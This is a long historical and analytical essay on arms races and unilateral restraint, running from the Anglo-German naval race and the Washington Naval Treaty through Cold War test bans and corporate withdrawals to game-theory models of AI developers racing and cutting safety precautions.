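Historians disagree about how much the German fleet drove British policy. Some naval historians, whom Seligmann calls revisionists, argue British leaders worried more about French and Russian cruisers that could attack trade across the oceans. On this view, the Admiralty used public alarm about Germany to get a bigger budget. Seligmann replies that Russia had lost most of its fleet to Japan by 1905, and that Germany's ports were close to a poorly defended stretch of the British coast. Bönker, who takes a position between them, thinks other dangers shaped British shipbuilding until well after 1906, and that Germany became the main concern only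 by about 1908.

Even if the revisionists are right about the early years, Britain was less free than Germany to stop once the race was under way. It had only a small army and imported much of its food, so a defeat at sea could have starved it into surrender. In a speech in Glasgow in February 1912, Churchill called the British navy a necessity and the German navy "more in the nature of a luxury". The remark infuriated Germans, but Germany already had the strongest army in Europe and would have remained a great power with a much smaller fleet.

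Many Germans feared that the Royal Navy would attack their fleet in harbour without warning, as it had attacked the Danes at Copenhagen a century earlier. German trade also depended on sea routes that Britain could close, as it did in the First World War. These fears gave Germany a reason to want a navy, but they don't explain why it persisted with a failing plan. Tirpitz's fleet did not prevent the blockade, and building it had helped to make Britain an enemy.

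By 1912 Germany could not improve its position by building faster. If it had added ten ships to its 26 and Britain had added twenty to its 45, as Churchill threatened, the German fleet would have gone from 58 percent of the size of Britain's to 55 percent. Building more made sense only if Britain eventually stopped paying to keep up, and Churchill intended to show that it would not.

The best evidence that Germany had a choice is that its own government was divided. Bethmann Hollweg and the Foreign Office wanted to limit shipbuilding for the sake of relations with Britain, and the treasury secretary resigned in 1912 over naval spending. Tirpitz could block them because the emperor supported him. Shipbuilders and a large navy league made it harder for any German government to cut back, and the emperor took every British proposal as an insult. But these pressures came from Germans who wanted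 the fleet. Britain's shipbuilding gave Tirpitz a good argument for building more ships, but it did not force Germany to build them.

Britain also had some choice. It ordered more ships in 1909 than it needed, and in 1912 it might have obtained a smaller German programme by pledging neutrality. That might have been a bad bargain, though, because the pledge would have made France easier to defeat.

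### How far the race contributed to war

The naval race did not start the First World War directly. The crisis of July 1914 began in the Balkans, and by then the two governments had learned to treat the naval question separately. Bönker thinks the race did its damage earlier, by making each country distrust the other and leaving diplomats less room to compromise. He adds that losing the race made German leaders more afraid of national decline, which encouraged them to take risks in 1914. 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* gives the naval race a more direct role, but notes that most historians who have studied it see the connection as indirect. Several historians find stronger evidence that the competition between armies helped cause the war.

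If the naval race mattered mainly because it spread distrust, even an agreement that saved little money could have been useful. But an agreement in 1913 might have come too late, because by then German and Russian soldiers were more worried about each other's armies and railways.

### Hughes offers to scrap his own ships

The German fleet was gone by 1921, but three of the countries that had defeated Germany were starting a new naval race. In 1916 the United States had decided to build a navy at least as strong as Britain's, and it now had 15 new battleships and battle cruisers under construction. Japan was building its own, and Britain had designed four that would be larger still.

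On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing which ships the three largest naval powers should scrap, many of them by name. He offered to give up all 15 of the new American ships. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on them, and some were over 80 percent complete. He asked Britain and Japan for similar sacrifices. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921) includes the speech and the proposal.

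| Country | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 |

Newspapers, including The Tampa Times, put the total at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The 66 excludes the four British ships that nobody had begun to build, but the tonnage includes them. Britain would keep 22 large warships, the United States 18 and Japan 10, according to The Spectator (1921).

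Hughes's opening offer was generous, but the United States would scrap its ships only if the other powers accepted. He said that no naval power "should be expected to make these sacrifices alone". He also refused to negotiate a slower race. He argued that one country's programme inevitably led to another's, so the only adequate solution was to end the competition at once.

### What the treaty limited

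The five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and aircraft carriers. The full text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of Foreign Relations of the United States.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
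| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three figures are in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, so a country could not make up for having fewer ships by building bigger ones. The powers also agreed to lay down no new capital ships for ten years, apart from a few listed exceptions.

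The powers made an exception for one Japanese ship, the Mutsu, after hard bargaining. Hughes had wanted Japan to scrap it, listing it as launched but unfinished. Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in service, and Japan refused to give it up. To keep the balance, the agreement let the United States finish two more of its new ships and Britain build two, in exchange for scrapping older ones.

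In return for accepting a smaller fleet, Japan also got an agreement that the United States, Britain and Japan would not build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the American islands near Japan but not Hawaii. A fleet far from its bases cannot easily fight a long campaign, so the ban made it harder for the American and Japanese navies to attack each other. This eased the security dilemma in a way that a ratio of fleet sizes could not by itself.

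The treaty required each country to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, laid the keel and finished building, and to give the ship's main dimensions, but it did not send inspectors into shipyards. Britain and Germany had quarrelled over such dates in 1909. Hughes had even proposed to forbid countries from making guns, engines or parts of hulls before they authorised the ship, which would have dealt with the Admiralty's worry about Krupp.

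Under the treaty's scrapping rules, a country had six months after the treaty took effect to make a condemned ship useless for war, usually by removing its guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments. It then had another year to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Countries could not evade the limits by selling warships to foreign navies.

Any country could leave the treaty from the end of 1936 if it gave two years' notice. A battleship took about three years to build, so the other countries would have time to respond before the one leaving had a new battleship ready. This made the treaty safer to sign.

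### The race moves to cruisers

Hughes had also wanted to limit smaller ships. He proposed limiting Britain and the United States to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each and Japan to 270,000, with separate limits on submarines. The conference could not agree because France wanted more submarines than Britain would tolerate, and Britain would not limit the small warships it needed to hunt them.

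The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but let each country build as many as it liked. All the main navies began ordering cruisers of the largest permitted size, so a limit meant to keep cruisers small became the standard for new ones. Countries that could not compete in battleships competed in these cruisers instead. An agreement to limit AI could have a similar effect if it covered only one way of making systems more powerful.

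In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy stayed away. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones because it had fewer bases, and the talks ended without agreement. At London in 1930 the three powers set limits on all three types of ship, including 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. They also extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new limits on cruisers.

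The Washington treaty remained useful even though the naval powers turned to building cruisers. A 10,000-ton cruiser cost far less than a 35,000-ton battleship, and the powers destroyed dozens of large warships. But it was easier to check the number of ships than their weight. An attaché could count the cruisers in a harbour but could not weigh them, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit.

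Many Japanese officers had never accepted the ratio. They believed that Japan needed 70 percent of American strength to defend its own waters, and the Washington treaty had allowed it 60 percent in capital ships. Their influence grew after the London treaty and after the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new naval conference. When the limits expired at the end of that year, the powers returned to building battleships. The Yamato, which Japan laid down in 1937, was nearly twice the size the treaties had permitted.

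### What had changed since 1912

Some of the conditions that made the Washington treaty possible already existed before the First World War. Battleships were just as hard to hide in 1912, and an Anglo-German agreement would have needed only two signatures. These conditions would have made an agreement easier to keep, but they did not give Germany a reason to sign one.

| Condition | Britain and Germany, 1912 | Washington, 1922 |
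|---|---|---|
| Ships that rivals could count | Yes, though they disputed building times | Yes, and they had to report the main dates |
| Few parties | Two | Five, with all the leading navies |
| Shared wish to save money | Britain yes, Germany divided | Yes |
| Public support for limits | Divided, with strong navy leagues | Strong after the war |
| Agreement on relative strength | No | Yes, though Japanese officers resented it |
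| Settlement of political disputes | No | Partial, covering China and the Pacific |

Britain and Germany both complained about the cost of their ships, but each kept spending more on them. By 1921 Britain was deep in war debt, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the rest of the American programme. Hughes was therefore giving up ships that the United States might not have finished, so his offer was a smaller sacrifice than it looked. The United States still gave up the chance to have the world's largest navy, since it was rich enough to outbuild Britain.

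The most important difference between 1912 and 1921 was who proposed the limit and on what terms. In 1912 Britain held first place and asked Germany, the challenger, to stay behind, when the whole plan of Germany's navy minister, Tirpitz, was to narrow the gap. In 1921 the challenger was the United States, and it proposed to stop in return for equality. Japan accepted a lower place, but the Americans calculated, counting a half-built ship as half a ship, that the ratio gave Japan slightly more than its existing share. Japan's navy minister, Tomosaburō Katō, signed the treaty himself because he thought his country could not afford a race with the United States, whereas Tirpitz had been the man most determined to prevent an agreement.

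The powers at Washington also dealt with some of the quarrels behind the shipbuilding. The United States, Britain, Japan and France signed a separate treaty that replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried the Americans. The signatories of another treaty promised to respect China's independence. Haldane had tried to combine naval limits with a political settlement too, but Britain would not promise neutrality and Germany would not drop its navy bill.

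The political settlement was the weakest part. Japanese battleships were as easy to count in 1934 as in 1922, and the treaty's rules on notice worked as intended. But Japan's leaders now wanted to dominate China and no longer thought a fleet three-fifths the size of America's would let them do it.

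## What happened when states and firms held back alone?

Hughes offered in 1921 to scrap American battleships only if the other naval powers gave up ships too. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a country in an arms race should make the first concession on its own, keep it small enough to be safe, and invite its rival to respond. Several states and firms have held back alone since the late 1950s, mostly without following his theory. Some of their rivals copied them, some ignored them and some took advantage.

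Rivals were most likely to follow when they could easily do without what the first state or firm had given up. But the first state or firm could usually do without it too, so these cases are weaker evidence of what happens to someone who gives up something important.

### Osgood's arms race in reverse

In an ordinary arms race, each country's threats provoke new threats from its rival. Osgood argued in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* that concessions could build on each other in the same way. He called his method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gave ten rules for it, which amount to this procedure:

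1. The country keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough ordinary forces to defend itself.
2. It announces a small concession in advance, as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond in some form.
3. It carries out the concession on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing.
4. If the rival responds, it makes a larger concession. If not, it goes on making concessions of about the same size for a considerable time.
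5. It chooses concessions that the rival can verify, and spreads them across different weapons and regions so that it does not become weak in any one of them.

Osgood wanted the country to invite a response from its rival without specifying one, because a precise demand would imply a threat. He also thought a rival's attitude would soften most after a concession it had chosen to make.

Irving's conditional pause limits the loss from holding back alone by ending if nobody joins it. Under Osgood's proposal, a country keeps making concessions even when nobody responds, but limits its loss by keeping them small.

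Suppose a country would lose 2 points if its rival took advantage of its first concession, and it doubles the size of the next concession each time the rival responds in kind. If the rival never responds, the country keeps its concessions the same size and loses at most 10 points over five of them. But if the rival matches the first four and cheats on the fifth, the country loses 32 points on the fifth alone. Bidgood, an arms control researcher who recommends GRIT for relations between the United States and Russia, notes a similar objection by Nicholas Wheeler. The method doesn't ensure that a rival who behaved well when little was at stake will still do so when the temptation is greater.

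### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. In 2001, an American government study tentatively concluded that the fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

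At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing unilaterally. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so it gave up little by stopping then. The Americans and British tested through the summer anyway, but the announcement put them under heavy political pressure. In August President Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the other two countries did the same, starting when negotiations on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. All three hurried through more tests in September and October. The joint moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

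The negotiators could not agree on how to check a permanent ban. Scientists from both sides had concluded that 170 listening posts could detect nearly all tests except small underground ones, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors about 20 times a year, while the Soviet Union would usually accept only three visits. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, admitted in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

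The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in 1961 that the moratorium was delaying new weapons and endangering the country, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev's generals were also pressing him to end it, and on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. The White House (1961) called this "primarily a form of atomic blackmail". Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, said that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that his country could not let it keep that advantage. Germany had a similar reason to refuse Churchill's naval holiday, since a freeze favours the country that is ahead.

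The Soviet Union must have used the pause to prepare its large autumn series of tests while the Americans held back. One bomb it exploded in October 1961 had an estimated force of 50 million tons of TNT. President Kennedy resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet test in the series, but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

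The American loss was nevertheless limited. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought that new atmospheric tests would be militarily useful but that the country would be safe without them. The moratorium gave the world almost three years with very little new fallout, though France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960.

### Kennedy tries again in 1963

Kennedy announced on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again unless another country did. Five days later Khrushchev welcomed the speech and, by Osgood's account, said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. That month the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

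Osgood considered this the one real test of his strategy outside the laboratory. The order of events fits his theory well, and the two sides' concessions were roughly equal in importance. But Kennedy was probably not following the theory. His papers include a copy of Osgood's book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987). Bundy also said Kennedy had planned no concessions beyond the speech.

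The treaty also had causes other than the speech. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they had been writing to each other secretly. Kennedy's envoy in Moscow believed Khrushchev also wanted the treaty to isolate China, which was about to become a nuclear power. Still, Khrushchev had rejected a ban limited to these kinds of tests until late spring 1963, so the friendlier atmosphere probably helped.

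Neither country gave up much under the treaty, which let both keep testing underground. The United States had already finished a long series of atmospheric tests in November 1962, and in August 1963 American officials began preparing for more powerful underground tests. Burr and Montford call the treaty an important success for public health but a failure to restrain the arms race, because it helped make underground testing routine.

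The concessions soon stopped. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist who studied the episode, found that the Russians had begun to offer concessions too, which put pressure on Washington to respond. The administration thought hopes were rising too high, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching. Etzioni's account suggests a limit that Osgood had not stressed. A government may make a small concession willingly but hesitate when its rival's response puts pressure on it to make a bigger one.

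### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States stopped developing them, destroyed its stocks and let American and foreign journalists watch. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention that banned the weapons but provided no inspectors.

By then the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own programme, which became the largest any country has ever had. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make diseases such as plague harder to treat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

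The Soviet Union's expansion of its biological weapons program after Nixon renounced such weapons is the strongest warning against trusting a rival to follow, but it is much weaker evidence that his restraint caused the expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, identified six factors behind the Soviet decision, and none was a wish to exploit the American withdrawal. Soviet archives are closed, so he relied mainly on interviews with scientists, who had not taken part in the highest decisions.

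One of those factors was lobbying by scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money to rebuild Soviet genetics, which had fallen far behind the West's. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's leaders would pay nothing for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He could argue that the Americans were bound to use genetic engineering for weapons, and he had influence with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

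The Soviet authorities also told their scientists that the American programme had continued. A Soviet delegation visited former weapons laboratories in 1972 and saw buildings that the Americans were converting to cancer research, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Showing that the Americans had opened no other laboratory would have been harder than showing that these had closed.

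American intelligence services made this problem worse by feeding the Soviet Union false information suggesting that a secret American programme existed. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, called this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported their conclusion that Soviet officials, wrongly believing the Americans were producing more of an anthrax weapon, had probably increased their own production. Osgood had warned that a country must not mix conciliation with hostile acts, since each would make the other hard to believe.

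Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry doubted that biological weapons were useful. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision might have strengthened their case, but they lost the argument.

The official American review had found that biological weapons offered no compelling military advantage, but the country's own secret trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon played down their value so that poorer countries would not acquire them as a cheap substitute for nuclear bombs. The United States could still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons, but it became more exposed to a surprise because it knew little about what Soviet scientists were making.

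### The withdrawals of 1991

President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. It removed about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 missile warheads from Europe, and destroyed them along with another 400 at home. It also took nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Bush called on the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make these withdrawals depend on its answer.

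The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, answered eight days later with a promise to destroy all Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take nuclear weapons off ships. Koch (2018) wrote in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the response was faster and more positive than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted.

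A treaty on so many weapons might have taken years, and Bush wanted to act quickly. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and Bush feared that small, portable warheads would end up with newly independent republics or thieves. Gorbachev had his own reasons to collect them, and Koch thinks the republics were more willing to hand over weapons that Russia had promised to destroy.

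The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. Nobody outside Russia knows how many warheads Russia destroyed. The two governments sent each other progress reports at first, but the Russian ones grew less informative and then stopped. The American officials Koch interviewed still considered the arrangement a success, because they had been willing to make the cuts alone and thought partial Russian compliance far better than none.

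They were willing partly because the weapons had lost much of their value. A study for Colin Powell, the head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found nuclear artillery expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete now that ordinary weapons were so accurate, according to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security. Some civilian officials in the Defense Department strongly opposed getting rid of it. The Senate had also voted that month against paying for three new missiles, and Bush's announcement cancelled all three.

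Gorbachev also gave up little. He took the Soviet bombers off alert, though they were not routinely on alert, and retired three submarines that a treaty already required the Soviet Union to eliminate. He also suggested that both sides put the nuclear bombs of their front-line aircraft into storage. This would have removed the remaining American ones from Europe, and the United States refused.

### Facial recognition and the police

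In June 2020, during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three large American technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police. Researchers had found that such software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people, especially women. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced that it would halt police use for one year, and later extended the halt indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until Congress passed a law on the subject.

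The three companies acted within four days of each other, so the later two may have been following IBM, though all three faced the same public anger. The specialist suppliers did not join them. Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, presented the departures as a reason for police to rely on it. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used its system for nearly a million searches.

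Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had warned of this in 2020. He said the public might be no better off if all the responsible companies left the market to those that would not take a stand, and he asked Congress to act. Prince made the same argument for a rule, but Microsoft both asked for the rule and stopped selling.

All three companies gave up little money by stopping. IBM earned little from facial recognition, and an Oregon sheriff's office, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, paid only a few dollars a month for it. The companies also had little influence to lose, because police forces already bought much of their software from specialists. When Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match, they were using a system from DataWorks Plus, a specialist supplier. The withdrawals kept the three companies out of a business they considered harmful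 but did little to change what the police could buy.

### CVS stops selling cigarettes

The American pharmacy chain CVS announced in February 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco, and by September it had removed tobacco from its roughly 7,700 shops. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year, or 1.6 percent of its revenue, in sales to customers who came in for tobacco. Walgreens, its main rival, kept selling cigarettes.

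When CVS stopped selling cigarettes, some of its customers seem to have stopped buying them rather than going to another shop. A team led by Jennifer Polinski, most of whose members worked for CVS, studied the effect in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2017. In 13 states where CVS had a large share of the pharmacy market, cigarette purchases fell by about 1 percent compared with states where it had no shops. Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely than comparison households to stop buying them.

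The researchers had a stake in a favorable result, and a household that stops recording purchases has not necessarily stopped smoking. But the finding is plausible, because even a small inconvenience can help someone who is trying to quit. An actor can therefore do some good by stopping even if every rival continues.

CVS gained in other ways when it stopped selling tobacco. It also managed prescription plans for employers and wanted to present itself as a health company. Within two months, it was offering employers a plan that charged their workers more for prescriptions from pharmacies that still sold tobacco. Its total revenue rose in 2014 despite the lost sales.

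### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The next year DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it then disputed the evidence for more than a decade.

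In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required halving CFC use by the end of the century. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators in early March 1988 that the science did not justify going further. Later that month, after an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Other producers made similar commitments, and in 1990 governments agreed to a full phase-out.

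DuPont's decision carried little financial risk. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, or 2 percent of its revenue, and it was working on substitutes that would sell for more. Customers had little reason to buy the expensive new gases while the cheap old ones were available, so DuPont stood to gain from a rule that banned CFCs for everyone. Critics accuse AI developers of seeking the same kind of advantage from regulation. The CFC rule was still a good one, though many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases.

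The change in DuPont's position also shows that scientific evidence mattered. DuPont's commercial interest did not change during March 1988, but the panel's report made the company's earlier promise hard to break.

### When rivals followed

The results depended less on how generous the first move was than on what the rival would have to give up.

| Result | Who held back | What they could use or sell instead | Rule binding rivals |
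|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Kennedy, 1963 | Underground tests | Treaty within two months |
| Copied, though Russian cuts are uncertain | Bush, 1991 | Long-range nuclear and ordinary weapons | None |
| Copied | DuPont, 1988 | New gases at higher prices | Treaty already signed |
| Not copied by main rival, cost little | CVS, 2014 | Its other products and services | None |
| Not copied by specialists, cost little | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, 2020 | Their other products | No federal law |
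| Exploited | United States and Britain, 1958–1961 | Existing weapons and laboratory work | Talks without a treaty |
| Exploited | Nixon, 1969 | Nuclear weapons | Ban without inspectors |

Having a substitute for what was given up helped most when the rival had one too. In 1963 both superpowers could still test nuclear weapons underground, and in 1991 neither needed nuclear artillery. Nixon also had a substitute for the biological weapons he renounced, but genetic engineering had just made such weapons more attractive to some Soviet officials. IBM could stop selling facial recognition to the police with little loss, whereas Clearview AI depended on those sales.

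An enforced rule gives rivals a reason to hold back that does not depend on goodwill. DuPont could expect other CFC producers to face the same limits under the Montreal Protocol, which also restricted trade with countries that did not join. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors or comparable enforcement, so the Soviet Union could sign it and continue its weapons program.

Rivals also need to see the restraint and believe in it. Seismographs and air samples could detect most nuclear tests, which made it difficult to cheat but did not stop the Soviet Union from openly resuming them. Visibility matters less between companies selling to the public. Walgreens could see that CVS had stopped selling cigarettes, but it had no reason to copy a decision that might bring Walgreens more customers.

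### Actors give up what they value least

Suppose ten companies sell a harmful product. It brings in 1 percent of revenue at one company, 2 percent at another and at least 30 percent at each of the other eight. If only the first two stop selling it, a study of the companies that stopped will find that restraint costs at most 2 percent of revenue. That finding would greatly understate the cost for the other eight.

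In the real cases, the states and firms that held back gave up little that they depended on. CVS and DuPont each put about 2 percent of their revenue at risk, and Bush gave up artillery shells that his own military planners considered nearly useless. Most of the banks that cut back before 2008 had other profitable businesses. Such limited restraint can still be valuable, since the withdrawals of 1991 removed thousands of dangerous weapons. But these cases give little support to the claim that an actor could stop its main activity and survive.

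The same bias affects judgements about rivals. Osgood's theory predicts that small concessions will lead to larger ones, but in 1963 and 1991 both sides mainly offered things they could spare and held back when asked for things they valued more. Kennedy was assassinated within six months and the Soviet Union collapsed within three. With more time, the two sides might have gone further, so these cases cannot settle whether the theory is right.

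The test moratorium is the closest case to both sides giving up something they badly wanted. Although their generals believed testing was essential, the two governments held back for almost three years without a treaty. But each had agreed to stop only if the other did, and both kept thousands of people working in their bomb-design laboratories, ready to resume testing.

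## Does the AI race make stopping alone futile?

The United States lost little when the Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, because it could quickly resume testing. An AI developer that stops alone may fear that it could not recover by restarting, because a rival could build superintelligence in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to experts, no company could credibly slow down alone without risking losing ground to less cautious rivals.

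That is probably true of the company's position in the market. But stopping is futile only if it also leaves the world no safer. That depends on whether the danger comes only from whoever finishes first, how careful the remaining developers are, and whether they change course in response to its decision.

### Three situations that people call a race

In a bubble, everyone hopes to get out before the others, and someone who leaves early gives up income but avoids the crash. In an arms race, safety depends on relative strength, so a country that stops building falls behind its rival but keeps the weapons it has. In a patent race or similar contest, the winner takes most of the value, and a close second may do no better than someone who never entered.

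AI competition has elements of all three. Spending on data centres looks most like a bubble. Martin cited a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP next year, and noted that AI shares fell the week the developers called for a slower pace. Each company has a reason to keep building while investors reward growth, and each could end up with computing power it cannot pay for. Unlike a hedge fund, which can sell its shares in weeks, a developer cannot easily sell a half-built data centre. But it can use its chips to serve customers instead of training stronger models, so slowing research need not waste the buildings.

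The rivalry between the United States and China is closer to an arms race, because computing power and skill at cyberattacks matter mainly in comparison with the other side's. Selling AI to businesses is more like ordinary competition, in which a company that falls three months behind loses some customers but can win them back. Superintelligence might be a prize that only the first developer can win, if the first system could prevent anyone else from building another. A developer that uses this possibility to justify every product launch is exaggerating what it would lose by waiting.

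### Racing to the precipice

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Whether disaster follows depends only on how careful the winner was. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
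- µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, skimping on safety is an easy way to win.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI turns out safe if it wins.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely.

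Suppose two teams compete with µ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If only one cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54 (0.9 × 0.595), so each team has an incentive to cut.

The teams stop cutting safety when both reach a level of 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of only 0.25. A team that cut further, to 0.4, would win more often but have a slightly lower expected payoff (0.4 × 0.595, or 0.24). Going back up to 0.6 would also lower its payoff slightly (0.6 × 0.405, also 0.24). At 0.5, the race ends in disaster half the time, though each team has the same chance of winning as when both were completely safe.

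In general, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, choose a safety level of µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. The table applies their formulas with µ equal to 1.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
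| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |

Hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. The researchers were surprised to find that the race is also more dangerous when teams know something about their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

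By the same formula, if one of the two hostile teams in the first row drops out, the other has no rival and chooses complete safety, so the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero. If one of five leaves, the chance falls only from 80 to 75 percent. In this model, stopping alone is far from futile when there are few teams. But the model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by taking enough care. If nobody yet knows how to do that, the only developer left is still dangerous.

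Nor would a team this hostile choose to leave. It values a rival's safe success at zero, and it can expect 0.25 by staying.

### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

Later models give conditions under which two countries would both hold back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the first country to build the technology gets a payoff of *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of finishing first, with *x* less than half. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss *c* from a possible catastrophe.

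A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is less. For example, if winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and *x* is 0.3, accelerating is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. An expected harm from catastrophe of 10 would not stop the race, but an expected harm of 20 would make a joint halt stable if each country trusted the other to keep to it.

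The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the same idea as a probability. If the rival has paused and a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, building alone is a mistake once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have both put the danger at 10 percent or more. On those figures they should prefer a joint halt, even without enforcement, unless they value winning very highly. One commenter suggested that they might value it that highly if they expect the technology to save them from ageing and death.

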